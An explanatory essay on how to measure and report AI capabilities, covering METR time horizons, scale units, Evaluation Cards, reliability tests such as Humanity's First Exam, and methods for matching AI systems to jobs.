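*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a factor of 3.3 a year, though it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best models then had horizons of around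 110 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

Most human times in the new suite are estimates, which is understandable because timing several experts on a month-long task would be slow and expensive. But this weakens the result, because an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if the true number of hours were raised to the power 1.2, METR's estimates would be right for one-hour tasks, 1.7 times too long for 16-hour tasks and 2.1 times too long for 40-hour tasks. The real doubling time would then be 4.3 months instead of 3.6. Growth would still be very fast, so the broad finding doesn't depend on perfect estimates.

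Models did worse on the tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects that establishing one will remain difficult.

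METR can mark such work only because its staff are still good judges of it. If a model designed an evaluation whose merits the staff couldn't see, they might well give it a low mark. Adding judgement tasks makes the suite more representative, but it brings back the limit that measuring tasks in human time was supposed to avoid.

Results on real work are also much weaker than those on METR's software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the in-house horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the in-house horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google.

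METR's figures may still be right for its own tasks, which come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. But METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a software horizon shouldn't go into a capability profile as a general score for research or office work.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Epoch AI used this to build FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It chose problems for which a program can check a proposed answer, even though nobody knows a correct one. For example, a model may have to find a mathematical object with certain properties, and the program tests whether the proposed object has them.

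Other problems need a proof. If the model writes the proof in Lean, as in Epoch AI's Erdős test, a computer can check it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version of the problem matches the original, but they don't have to follow the whole proof. So a model far better than any mathematician could still get credit for its work.

Records can serve as test items too. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers. Mathematicians can combine two solutions made of whole numbers or fractions to get another, and the curve's rank is, roughly, how many independent solutions they need to generate all the rest. Publishing a curve and 32 independent solutions is enough to show that its rank is at least 32, because a computer can check them. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*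 (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

A record needs no new test items, since anyone can try to beat it. But the steps aren't equal. The record stood at 28 from 2006 to 2024, so one step took 18 years, while the next three took only a few months. The recent searches also used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new record therefore reflects people's work and the available computing power as well as the models' ability.

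No one knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit. If a model fails to find a curve of rank 33, the task might have been too hard for it, or no such curve might exist. Other open problems have the same drawback. Some are extremely hard, some have had little attention and turn out to be fairly easy, and some may have no solution in the form requested. An evaluator can't tell which kind a problem is until someone solves it, and even then learns little about how hard it was. If one model solves a problem and four others don't, its difficulty probably lies somewhere between their abilities.

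Good problems are scarce because they must have resisted serious attempts to solve them and have answers that a computer can check. Each can also be used only once, since the solution usually becomes public. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, which gives an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 log-odds units. This calculation assumes the problems are equally hard, which they surely aren't.

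This anchor works best in mathematics and for computer programs whose speed or correctness a machine can test. Social skill has no comparable test. If a model were better than any human mediator at settling family disputes, no program could confirm it, and human judges may prefer a model that flatters them. Evaluators could follow the families for a year to see whether the disputes return, but that is slow, and many other things affect the outcome.

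### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

Suppose an evaluator has chosen an anchor and plotted models on a chart, with dates on the x-axis and capability on the y-axis. Better models appear higher on the chart. The chart also shows how much better they are only if the y-axis is an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. According to an argument published in 2026, AI capability has "no good y-axis" in this sense.

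A measurement can have good units without being proportional to the thing people care about. For instance, a person who types twice as many words per minute as a colleague isn't necessarily twice as good at office work. To read amounts of capability from a chart, we need a test whose scores rise in proportion to capability, not just one whose scores rise with it.

A further problem with scales such as the ECI is that their units depend on the assumed curve. The logistic formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 98.2% to 99.3% as one unit each. Psychometricians sometimes use a curve based on the normal distribution instead. It looks almost the same and often fits the data about as well, but it makes the second rise only 61% as large as the first. The choice of curve matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, where the strongest models often score.

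The problem gets worse if each benchmark can have its own shape of curve, because researchers could then stretch some parts of the capability scale, squeeze others, and adjust the curves to match without changing the predicted scores. The data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The tests also change along with the models. Benchmark developers try to distinguish between current models, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the new benchmarks test the step-by-step reasoning that AI developers were then training models to do. Some of the acceleration that evaluators found in 2024 could therefore come from the change in tests.

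Treating minutes of time horizon as units of capability has strange consequences, even though minutes are real units with a real zero. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would mean that AI improved more between those two versions than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5.

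The same data look very different when counted in doublings. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, while the increase from one minute to 293 is 8.2.

Doublings may also be the more natural unit, because the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder instead of rising by a fixed amount. If each step in difficulty doubles the human time, a model that improves by one step a year will double its horizon every year. The exponential curve would then partly reflect how long people take on harder tasks. METR's results fit this idea fairly well, since a model's horizon roughly doubles with every six percentage points it gains on the task suite.

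### Replies from defenders of the scales

METR doesn't present the time horizon as a measure of general capability, and lists many things it doesn't mean. METR also defends the exponential trend as a finding. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. Both points are correct, but they concern growth in minutes, so someone can accept them and still think minutes are the wrong unit for capability.

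Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis bears more directly on the units. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They dropped this assumption and used results from 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore increased much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. The new curve also predicted results on withheld tasks better than the straight line, mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

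They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. This is a good defence of METR's chart when its vertical axis counts doublings, because the points are close to those on a standard ability scale. The match can't show that the ability scale has the right units, because that scale also assumes a logistic curve.

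Nguyen and Fithian don't assume the straight line will continue. The longest tasks in their data were about 30 hours, and difficulty might rise faster or slower beyond that. Models with week-long horizons are already past that range.

Another defence relies on the Rasch formula, in which each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. But this holds only when every item has the same slope, which isn't true of benchmarks. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure the odds of answering such items correctly, not mathematical ability itself.

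Epoch AI's case for treating its index as linear relies partly on agreement with other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three measures but not in a fourth, WeirdML. The agreement among the three would be stronger evidence if they were more independent, because all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

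Defenders can also cite the history of temperature measurement. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings between fixed points, and nobody could say which was right until physicists had a theory of heat. AI may one day have such a theory. For now, the critics seem right about units of capability. Their argument is weaker against more modest uses of these units, because an employer can have good reasons to care how many hours of work a model can do, whether or not hours measure intelligence.

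### What the order of the models can support

If only the order of the scores is reliable, a claim is safe when it stays true under any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps better models above worse ones.

| Claim | Safe if only the order is known? |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than Model B at these tasks | Yes |
| The best model passed the best human tested in June | Yes |
| Model A solves 80% of tasks like these | Yes |
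| One company took seven months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, and another took twelve | Yes |
| Model A is twice as capable as Model B | No |
| Progress was faster this year than last year | No |
| Model A's lead is bigger in mathematics than in law | No |

The companies' times are comparable because both companies covered the same part of the scale. Last year's progress and this year's cover different parts, so rescaling one part can reverse the conclusion about which year's progress was faster. Large differences are harder to attribute to the scale, though. If models improved by one unit last year and 20 this year, someone who denies that progress accelerated has to argue that the scale's units are very uneven.

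Which model has the higher average across domains can also depend on the scale used. Suppose Model X scores 1 and 8 in two domains, and Model Y scores 4 in both. X has the higher average, 4.5 to 4. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order of the models in each domain, but gives Y the higher average, 2 to 1.91. If X had scored higher in both domains, no rescaling that kept the order in each domain could have put Y ahead.

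Human percentiles let an evaluator compare a model's abilities across domains only within the human range. There, an evaluator can call a model uneven because it is at the 99th percentile of people in one domain and the 40th in another. If the model beats everyone in both mathematics and chess, the evaluator has no common unit for measuring which lead is larger.

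## Publishing a profile and using it

After choosing the domains and fixing the scales, an evaluator has to decide what to publish. A list of scores alone is easy to read, but a buyer can't tell from it how much to trust the scores. The invented profile below adds the information a buyer would need to judge that.

| Domain | Level | 95% range | Easy items right on every attempt | Tester | Set-up |
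|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4.2 | 3.9–4.5 | 93% | Outside laboratory | Model alone |
| Natural science | 4.6 | 4.3–4.9 | 95% | Developer | Model with web search |
| Visual perception | 3.1 | 2.4–3.8 | 71% | Outside laboratory | Model alone |
| Hearing | Not tested | | | | |

The model's level is higher in science than in logic, but this may not mean it is better at science, because the two ranges overlap, the developer ran the science test, and the model could look up the facts.

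### The details behind each score

Error ranges matter most when scores are close. On a dimension called information integration and control, Prunty and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Flash at 5.06 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.90. The standard deviation of a system's estimate on that dimension averaged 0.38. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.54, so it is only weak evidence that Flash is the stronger model on this dimension. The study's main charts show only the central estimates, and the ranges appear in a separate figure.

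An untested domain should stay blank. A model's other scores predict the missing one fairly well, but a score filled in this way will always be close to the model's general level, so it hides the unevenness that a profile is meant to show. A zero is also misleading, unless the model tried the test and failed or, like GPT-4 with hearing, couldn't take it at all.

The profile also has to state what help the model had, because changing the testing software raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, asks developers to disclose the reasoning budget, the maximum answer length, the number of attempts and the version of the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools.

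### A model or a whole system

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* defends testing a system with its built-in tools on the grounds that the human brain is also made of connected modules. The paper concedes that, awkwardly, the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Prunty and colleagues tested models without such additions, and explain how this can understate the abilities of the system a company would deploy. For example, one of their dimensions is object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. If a model lacks this knowledge, a program running in the background can supply it by keeping track of every object.

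Buyers mostly need scores for the system, while developers who want to know what to fix need scores for the model. Either kind is useful if it is clearly labeled, but a system's profile goes out of date whenever the developer changes the harness, even if the model's name stays the same. A system's profile therefore needs a date and version numbers for the model and the harness.

### Evaluation Cards

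Few published results come with this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting format that the EvalEval Coalition built to show what is missing. The accompanying software collects published results, matches different names for the same model, and attaches four signals to the scores. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

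| Signal | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Do the published settings allow someone else to rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description has an entry? | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score? | For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one of the two had |
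| Comparability | Do different reporters get different scores? | In 94 of 181 cases with several organisations, scores differed by more than 5% |

For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers disclosed none.

Every score also has a path that shows where it came from. The path for GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" leads to a collection run by Artificial Analysis, then to a 500-problem version of the benchmark, then to its advanced section and the scoring rule. Two scores with the same label but different paths may not be comparable. Readers can choose between a research view, which lists the missing settings, and a plain-language summary for officials and other non-specialists.

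The Coalition's rules suit a capability profile well. The Coalition never estimates a missing score, shows developers' and outsiders' results side by side without merging them, and doesn't grade anyone for leaving things out.

Some of the gaps may be collection errors, since the software draws on leaderboards and converted log files and could miss a setting that a developer reported only in an appendix. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements on short tests. A fully documented test can still be a bad one. Evaluation Cards are organised mainly by benchmark, so they can document the evidence behind a profile, but someone still has to turn that evidence into scores for each ability.

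### Report cards in words

Two years earlier, *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) described models in prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers in one subject, a few questions at a time, and wrote a summary of about ten short entries. After each batch, it added to the summary, or merged the old and new versions if they were getting too long.

A written description can show a kind of mistake that a percentage hides. Llama-3-8B was asked how many ways there are to choose three cards of different suits from a pack. The answer is 4 × 13³, or 8,788, because there are four ways to choose the suits and 13 cards in each. The model multiplied 13 by 12 by 11 and got 1,716. Its report card, written from other questions, described a weakness in this area of mathematics.

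Yang and colleagues tested whether the cards were specific enough to tell models apart. They gave another language model the cards of two models and both models' answers to a three-question quiz, and asked it to match each card to the right set of answers. Guessing would succeed half the time. For comparison, they replaced the cards with sample answers from each model. They also tried a simple rule without cards, which matched the better set of quiz answers to the model with the higher score in the subject.

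| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | – |

On the seven school and college subjects the researchers tested, the cards beat the simple rule by at most three points, and by less than two on average. In physics, a page of prose was hardly more useful for telling models apart than knowing which one had the higher score. The cards did much better than the rule on willingness to change. Sample answers did better still there, partly because the guesser could recognise a model's turns of phrase. When the researchers removed those clues, the sample answers lost more accuracy than the cards did.

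A card could pass this test by describing only a model's style, so Yang and colleagues also tested faithfulness. A language model read pairs of cards and judged which of the two models was more capable, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. They compared these with Elo ratings based on the models' answers. The ratings from the cards agreed with those from the answers more closely than Chatbot Arena ratings or ratings from a few sample answers did.

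Eighteen volunteers rated the cards above 4 out of 5 on average for relevance, informativeness and clarity. But language models' ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers', which is a reason for caution about tests judged by a language model. The cards seem most useful as notes beside the scores, to show readers what sort of physics question a model gets wrong.

### Why a level needs a reliability figure

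An ability level marks the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, so it doesn't show a buyer how often the model will fail on much easier work.

Two models with the same success rate on easy questions can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose Model P always gets the same 90% of questions right, while Model Q has a 90% chance on every question. If both try each question four times, P gets 90% of the questions right every time, but Q does so on only 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An employer can find out which questions P gets wrong and give those to a person, but someone has to check all of Q's answers. For this reason, Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails predictably can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails at random.

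Small error rates also add up over a long job. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, the chance of a perfect run falls below half at 23 steps.

Humanity's First Exam, the DeepMind test of elementary tasks, measures this kind of consistency. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five of the 18 models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

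The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and got full credit for 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got full credit for 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

If Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. Its errors must therefore have clustered in a few prompts or families, which makes it more like Model P than you could tell from the single-attempt score. Astra could still sometimes do those tasks, since it and the other top five models all scored 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for success within four attempts.

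Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image, so a prompt with an image produced on average about twice as many wrong answers as a text prompt. The ratio would be higher if some of the other errors also involved images. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text and symbols.

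These percentages describe a selected set of easy questions. The researchers kept a seed question only if a failure would look absurd, at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and at least three of four human raters had answered it correctly. Even after that selection, Faisal reports, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. That figure doesn't show how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so the test is better evidence that models are inconsistent than that they are less consistent than people.

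A profile would ideally have such a figure for every domain, but this test is too small to provide them, with only two families for causal reasoning and three for arithmetic. An evaluator could instead run a sample of each domain's easier items several times and publish the share that the model gets right every time. This would require more runs but no new items.

### Matching systems to work

Prunty and colleagues show how an employer might use a profile. They describe AI systems and workplace activities using the same 18 capabilities, including planning, language and several kinds of memory, and calculate how well each system suits each activity.

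To profile the systems, the researchers collected 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated each item from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability it demands, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They dropped two capabilities, attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), on which the two models' ratings barely correlated. They merged the rest into eight dimensions because hard items tend to demand many capabilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one a system lacks.

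Their model of success falls between the compensatory and non-compensatory rules:

log-odds of success = intercept − ln(average of exp(−gap))

Each gap is the system's capability minus the item's demand, and the average covers only the dimensions the item needs. Suppose the intercept is 0 and a system is 2 above the demand on one dimension and 2 below it on another. This formula gives a 21% chance of success, compared with 50% from a plain average of the gaps and 12% from the worse gap alone. A strength therefore makes up for only a small part of a weakness.

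Prunty and colleagues checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose capabilities they had chosen. The correlation between true and estimated capabilities averaged 0.84 over the eight dimensions and was never below 0.76. When every system had its own intercept, the correlation for overall level was only 0.12, because raising all of a system's capabilities by one unit and lowering its intercept by one gives the same predictions. With one intercept for all systems, the correlation rose to 0.98.

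This shows that the calculation works if systems follow the formula. The simulated systems were built to follow it, and the researchers chose how heavily to penalise weaknesses partly by checking which setting best recovered the simulated profiles. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the formula against real systems' behaviour.

Some of the real scores are also extrapolations. Factual memory (called semantic memory in the paper) averaged 5.59 across the six systems, although no item required more than about level 4. Language averaged 4.02, although 97% of items required only level 1 or 2.

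### What the work requires

For the other half of the comparison, Prunty and colleagues surveyed workers in six broad kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. They kept 410 of the 539 responses after removing careless or incomplete ones. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then designed a "robot helper" for each activity by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most.

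The answers were surprisingly similar across activities. Planning, language and several kinds of memory got the most points for nearly every one. Respondents from partner companies and an online panel also gave similar weights to the same activities, with an average correlation of 0.80.

A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted average of its capabilities, on the logarithmic scale:

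suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c is a capability and each w is that capability's share of the points. An activity might need only planning and information control, weighted 60 to 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and 4.90 on these, so its suitability would be 0.6 × 4.25 + 0.4 × 4.90, or 4.51. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.37 and 5.06, which gives 3.45. Flash would be more suitable only if planning had less than 8% of the weight.

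Because the gaps were that large and the weights so alike, the ranking hardly changed between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18, and Gemini 3 Flash almost always came second. An employer choosing among these six systems would have done as well with a single overall score. The weights might matter more in a choice among closely matched models, because these six included much weaker ones, such as GPT-4o mini. Even in this group, GPT-4o mini ranked highest for building rapport among the four systems other than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

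Employers can also use the method to decide which activities to try automating first. At one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching looked like the best candidates, while problem solving was important but most of the systems scored poorly for it. These comparisons between activities are less reliable than the ranking of systems, because Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 means the same on every scale. If the planning scale started one unit too low, every system's suitability for a given activity would change by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same, but activities that depend on planning would look more or less suitable relative to the rest.

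A suitability score doesn't measure the chance of success, because the workers rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Planning might get 40 of the 100 points for a task that needs only very simple plans, where even a poor planner would be good enough. Prunty and colleagues suggest rating real work tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, so that an employer could check each requirement separately. For now, they recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

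### The OECD's exposure measure

*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026) makes a similar comparison for whole occupations. It maps the OECD's AI Capability Indicators to what each occupation requires in the same nine domains, then calculates an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to having the capabilities an occupation needs, so the occupation is more exposed.

The simplest index of this kind would add up the shortfalls:

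gap = sum of (required level − AI's level), counting only domains where AI falls short

The simplest way to calculate a total gap is to add the gaps in each domain, though the OECD may weight or combine the domains differently. The OECD's published ratings put AI at Level 2 for manipulation, social interaction, problem solving, and metacognition and critical thinking. Suppose a cook needs Level 4 for manipulation and no more than AI's rated level in every other domain. The cook's total gap is 2. A mediator who needs Level 4 for social interaction and Level 3 for both problem solving and critical thinking has a total gap of 2 + 1 + 1, or 4. The smaller total makes the cook look more exposed to automation, but a robot that can't handle the food can't do the job at all.

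According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Occupations that depend on judgement, responsibility and understanding other people had larger gaps. The result for office work is unsurprising, but those for production and food preparation are odder, given how limited the OECD considers robots to be. They might arise because a total can be small even when AI falls well short in one essential domain, if it does well enough in the others.

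The OECD also reports that some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. That breakdown is more useful than the total, since a school planning courses for cooks needs to know about robots in particular. The OECD doesn't present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

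Both this measure and the workplace study describe AI and the work separately, so researchers can update one description without redoing the other. The OECD's ratings are two years old and due for an update. They describe the best AI of any kind, so a small gap doesn't mean an employer can buy one product that does the job.

### How people misuse profiles

A radar chart, the usual picture of a profile, invites readers to compare areas. With n equally spaced spokes, the area is

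area = ½ × sin(360°/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

where each r is a score. Doubling every score makes the area four times as large. The order of the spokes matters as well. Scores of 90, 90, 30 and 30 enclose an area of 7,200, but if the designer alternates high and low scores, the area is 5,400. The model is the same in both charts.

Plotting each score as a dot, with a line for its range, avoids the problem because there is no area to compare. Prunty and colleagues published their results both ways but didn't test what readers conclude from either chart. Reuel and colleagues did interview people about Evaluation Cards. The responses were generally positive, and one policy specialist said the format saved a great deal of time, but the researchers have yet to run systematic tests with users.

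Developers can also train their models for whatever a profile measures. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* compares this to cramming, and argues that higher scores on that benchmark show only that models have got better at answering its kind of question. The usual safeguard is to keep some questions private. Scale Labs, which co-published Humanity's Last Exam, holds back a set of questions and periodically checks whether models do worse on them than on the public ones.

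DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private, which makes most of the answers hard to memorise. But comparing public and private scores would be a weak test for cheating, because the 112 public prompts form only 28 families. For a model that passes 86% of families, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Memorising every public answer would raise its public score by about 14 points, which is only just enough to distinguish from chance.

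Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from training heavily on the same kinds of task. A model trained to count objects in thousands of pictures will do better on hidden counting questions. It will have improved at counting, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of vision in general will expect too much. The remedy is to keep adding new kinds of task. DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. It is too early to know whether the contest will produce new kinds of task faster than developers train on them.

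Buyers may average the scores into a single number, which undoes their separation by domain and rewards developers for leaving domains blank. The invented model at the start of this section averages 3.97 over its three tested domains. If the developer had tested hearing and published a score of 2.0, the average would have dropped to 3.48.

Evaluation Cards offer a partial safeguard because readers can trace any summary figure back to the results behind it. Prunty and colleagues let buyers choose how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When they varied that choice, on average nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise comparisons between six systems came out the same way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place for only one activity, at the most forgiving setting. Averaging therefore did little harm for those systems. A buyer with firm requirements would do better to set a minimum for each domain and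 ask for a test of any important domain left blank.
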